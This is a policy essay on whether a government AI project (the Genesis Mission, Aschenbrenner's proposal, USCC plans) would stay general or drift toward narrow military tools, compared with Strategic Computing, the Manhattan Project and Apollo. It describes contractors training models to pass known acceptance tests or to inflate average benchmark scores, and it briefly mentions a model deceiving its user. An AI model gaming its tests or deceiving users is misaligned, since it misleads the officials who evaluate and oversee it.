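A defence ministry that ordered a general system would still need a way to test whether the contractor had delivered one. Suppose it writes 200 acceptance tests based on work at different military headquarters, and the contractor's model passes 190. The contractor could try to improve the model's general reasoning, which might fix some of the failures but on no predictable schedule, or it could train the model on thousands of examples that resemble the ten failed tests. If payment depends on passing within three months, the second option is much safer for the contractor. The model may then pass all 200 tests without getting better at anything else.

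Hidden tests would reduce this problem, as they did in DARPA's speech programme. They are harder to use in a large purchase, because a contractor that loses a payment over a test it never saw has good grounds to complain. Officials could give the contractor a few sample tests and describe the range of the hidden ones, but they would have to defend their choice of tests to lawyers and auditors.

Secrecy could also narrow a project by limiting who builds and uses the model. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face strict vetting, constant monitoring and limits on leaving. Some capable people would refuse these conditions. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who worked on the Navy's carrier software, for example, did not want security clearances. A secret model would also have fewer kinds of user. Members of the public try things that a model's builders never considered, and the attempts that fail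 show where the model is weak. Intelligence analysts would expose different weaknesses, but probably a smaller range of them.

Security could also delay the work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing parts might put Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Officials would have to either wait for safer equipment while private or foreign rivals moved ahead, or start with equipment they did not trust. Either choice would make the project harder to defend to Congress without some early success.

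Genesis is already under pressure to show early success. Trump's order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields including fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) named nearly 300 projects in energy, science and national security.

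Many of these projects are narrow, even when the Department of Energy describes them in broader terms. In October it announced 12 further awards, worth $159 million, to develop "Super Intelligence" for science. According to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), one team will simulate a particular fusion device, another will manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, and a third will design enzymes. A shared system for designing and running particle accelerators is broader, but it deals only with accelerators.

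Genesis is mostly civilian, so it provides a comparison that is missing from much of the earlier history. It has a very broad aim, yet it has paid for specialised tools without a request from the military. This suggests that choosing applications narrows the contracted work whether or not the customer is military. But Genesis is weak evidence about whether programmes abandon general research, because it was always meant to apply AI to science.

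Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, denies reports that his office is diverting funds from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports were right, money for open-ended science would be going to work on the named challenges. That would narrow the department's research even if every Genesis project succeeded.

### Why it might stay general

The builders of the Autonomous Land Vehicle gave up generality to meet their deadlines. Deadlines are less of a threat to generality now, because a team can start from a working general model. Such a team may still produce a narrow demonstration, but it does not have to abandon the general model.

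A defence ministry would also save money by using one model for many missions. It could spread the cost of training over intelligence reports, software, maintenance and planning, without deciding every use in advance. This advantage grows with the number of missions but disappears if each headquarters insists on its own version and tests. Whether that happens depends more on how the ministry organises itself than on what soldiers need.

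Fear of rivals could also keep the aim broad, because a government that believes China is close to AGI will want more than better logistics software. But fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project secured the money for Strategic Computing without settling how DARPA would spend it, and DARPA still organised the programme around three military applications.

What rivals are building also matters. Critics of the USCC's 2024 recommendation thought the commission had little evidence that China was racing to AGI. In March 2026, the commission's own working paper, *Two Loops*, described a different kind of competition, in which Chinese companies release open models that others can download and adapt. These models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, and that use produces real-world data.

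The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that Chinese open models were widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. It recommended an American alternative. A government worried about this kind of competition would want an inexpensive general model that companies could adapt to thousands of tasks. It would have much less reason to put a few hundred researchers in a secret laboratory.

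Officials can now also measure general progress without tying it to a particular weapon, by giving each new model a large set of tests in mathematics, law, programming, biology and other subjects. Kahn had no comparable tests when Cooper asked what another $100 million would buy.

An average score doesn't show how broadly a model has improved. Suppose two models are tested on 50 subjects. One gains 10 points in five subjects, and the other gains 2 points in 25. Both averages rise by one point, but the second model has improved more broadly. If officials reward only the average, a contractor can concentrate on the few subjects where points are easiest to gain. To prevent this, officials would need to publish the spread of the gains and keep some subjects secret until the end.

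### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as forecasts

Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project mainly to predict when a government will act. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility of an atomic bomb years before most officials took it seriously. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed a committee, but Enrico Fermi received only about $6,000 for research. For months, the committee also ignored a British report from March 1941 that the bomb was inevitable. The full effort began that December. Aschenbrenner expects the government's response to AI to be similarly delayed and then sudden.

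The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less helpful for forecasting what a government would build. By the end of 1941, physicists knew that uranium nuclei could split and release energy, and they had good reason to expect a chain reaction. Some important research remained, since they did not produce a controlled chain reaction until December 1942, but they already knew roughly what to look for from theory. Their goal was also extremely narrow, and they could prove they had reached it by exploding a bomb. No single event would prove that a machine could do every kind of mental work.

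The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can concentrate money and talented people on one device, but not that it can pursue a broad goal for several years without narrowing it. The project also had no large commercial rival. A state AI project would have to keep up with companies that already sell general models, or stop them.

Apollo is an even poorer model for research on intelligence because, as Kahn's colleagues objected, its engineers knew from the start how to reach their goal. Genesis has 297 projects with different goals, so it resembles a large grant programme more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, both of which the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has cited in support of it.

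Aschenbrenner's most useful comparison for the question of generality is with Boeing, which developed large bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. The military paid for a narrow product, and Boeing, which also had civilian customers, applied the methods in another market. AI contractors that kept their commercial customers would have the same reason to do so. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen only after the most dangerous period has passed, so defence could be the main customer for several years.

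### Whether training is now engineering

The objection to Apollo's methods was much stronger in 1983 than it would be now. A company planning a large training run can estimate some of the results in advance. In a simple version of the relationship, a language model's prediction error is

*a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the amount of computing and *a* and *b* are constants that engineers estimate from smaller runs. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Nobody in 1983 could have drawn such a curve for expert systems, because doubling the number of rules might improve a program, slow it down or introduce contradictions.

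Much of the remaining work also looks like construction. Engineers have to obtain chips, connect them, supply electricity and keep a long training run going when equipment fails. A government has experience managing these tasks and could reasonably set dates for them. This is the main reason to doubt that a national project would repeat the troubles of Strategic Computing, whose applications needed components that did not exist.

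But the curve predicts a model's average error, and officials would want to know whether the model could run a long investigation or notice its own mistakes. Researchers also keep finding better training methods, but nobody can schedule those discoveries or the ones needed to make a model reliably do what people intend. Aschenbrenner himself writes that in the most dangerous period, neither the problems nor their solutions will be fully clear in advance.

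A large project would therefore contain both predictable and uncertain work. Dated milestones suit data centres and established training methods, but they could again push teams towards whatever they can finish on time if managers apply them to uncertain research. The risk is greatest if a manager judges the whole project by its construction schedule.

### Predictions for each role

The table gives a prediction for each role and the evidence that would count against it. All three predictions assume that general models are still available at the start and that officials still want them.

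| Role of the state | Nearest precedents | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agreements of 2025, GenAI.mil | General models stay general, with many narrow tools built around them | The department prefers specially trained models that are worse at other work, and companies let their main models go the same way |
| Funder of private builders | IPTO's grants, Strategic Computing, Air Force open competitions | Broad contracts produce general systems or methods, while dated military demonstrations narrow the teams responsible for them | Teams with broad contracts drop general work that was succeeding, or teams with dated demonstrations keep improving just as broadly |
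| Sole builder | SAGE, and the Manhattan Project outside AI | The project starts general and drifts towards defence work over several years | After three or more years, the model has improved as much on hidden civilian tests as on military ones |

The prediction is most secure when the government is a customer. Companies earn far more from other buyers than from the Defense Department, and they would lose money by making their main models worse for everyone else. The department also benefits from improvements that others have paid for. A government customer can still use the law to pressure a supplier, as the dispute with Anthropic showed, but in that case it wanted fewer limits on how it used the model.

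When the government acts as a funder, how general the work is depends almost entirely on the contracts. The USCC's plan, as written, would probably support general work because it asked for AGI and named no weapon. Congress might change the plan, since members would want to know what the money had bought, and a demonstration of missile defence is easier to show them than a small improvement across 50 tests. The Air Force's open competitions suggest that officials can resist this pressure and still get technology they want, although those grants were tiny compared with a national AI project.

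The prediction is much weaker for a government that is the sole builder of advanced AI, because the US government has never been in that position and SAGE involved far simpler machines. A state project might also avoid the drift if its leaders had the freedom that Licklider had at IPTO. But they would have to keep that freedom while spending enough to attract constant attention from Congress, which Licklider never had to do.

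A sole builder would also be hard to judge because there would be no American competitor to compare it with. Observers would have to record the range of tests before the project began, then compare the project's progress with the earlier trend. If the project kept its results secret, outsiders might not learn that it had narrowed until a foreign company released a better system.

### What each outcome would mean for safety

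Most of the safety arguments for a government project assume that it would build a very general system. Aschenbrenner worries about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and thinks competing companies might rush its development. He thinks a single project with a lead over China could "spend some of our lead" on making the system safe. In his example, officials with unclear test results must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they hear that China has stolen the model.

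The example is also a problem for his argument. One national project would remove competition among American companies, but it might intensify competition with China. The USCC presented its proposed programme as a race, and an official who has promised Congress victory in a race will find it hard to stop for three months. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident a government would handle such decisions well, but he thinks it would do better than start-ups.

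Adam Thierer opposes government control in general. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he writes that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth, and he sees AI as the latest case. Aschenbrenner says he usually shares this preference for private enterprise but makes an exception because he expects superintelligence to be a weapon. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether the electricity or the nuclear comparison fits AI better.

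Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI with weapons of mass destruction and reject private control, but they disagree about the national security state. Aschenbrenner wants it to run the project because courts, laws and the military chain of command have long restrained its power. Ackerman thinks the AI companies are already too close to it. Public ownership would not settle this dispute, since a publicly owned company could work mainly for the armed forces or be forbidden to do so.

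One of Aschenbrenner's safeguards is that generals can refuse illegal orders. That protection depends on people having to carry out the orders. AI systems that did the work of many officers would weaken it unless they could also refuse, but the Defense Department proposed a contract for models with very low refusal rates. A general system could therefore be more dangerous under state control than under a company's control if nobody had decided which orders it should reject.

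A project that shifted toward narrow systems would bring different risks. Testers can check a single-purpose system more thoroughly, and it is less likely to do something nobody had considered, but it could still be a very dangerous weapon. The most general models would remain in private companies, so the state would have spent its money without gaining the control that Aschenbrenner thinks it needs. The state might also have fewer people who understood those models well enough to regulate them.

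A product built for a narrow task might still run on a general model. If a tool for planning supply convoys did, testing only its convoy plans would miss the model's ability to write software or deceive its user. Safety testers would need to examine the underlying model on many kinds of task, and a secret project would have to give them enough access and independence to do so.
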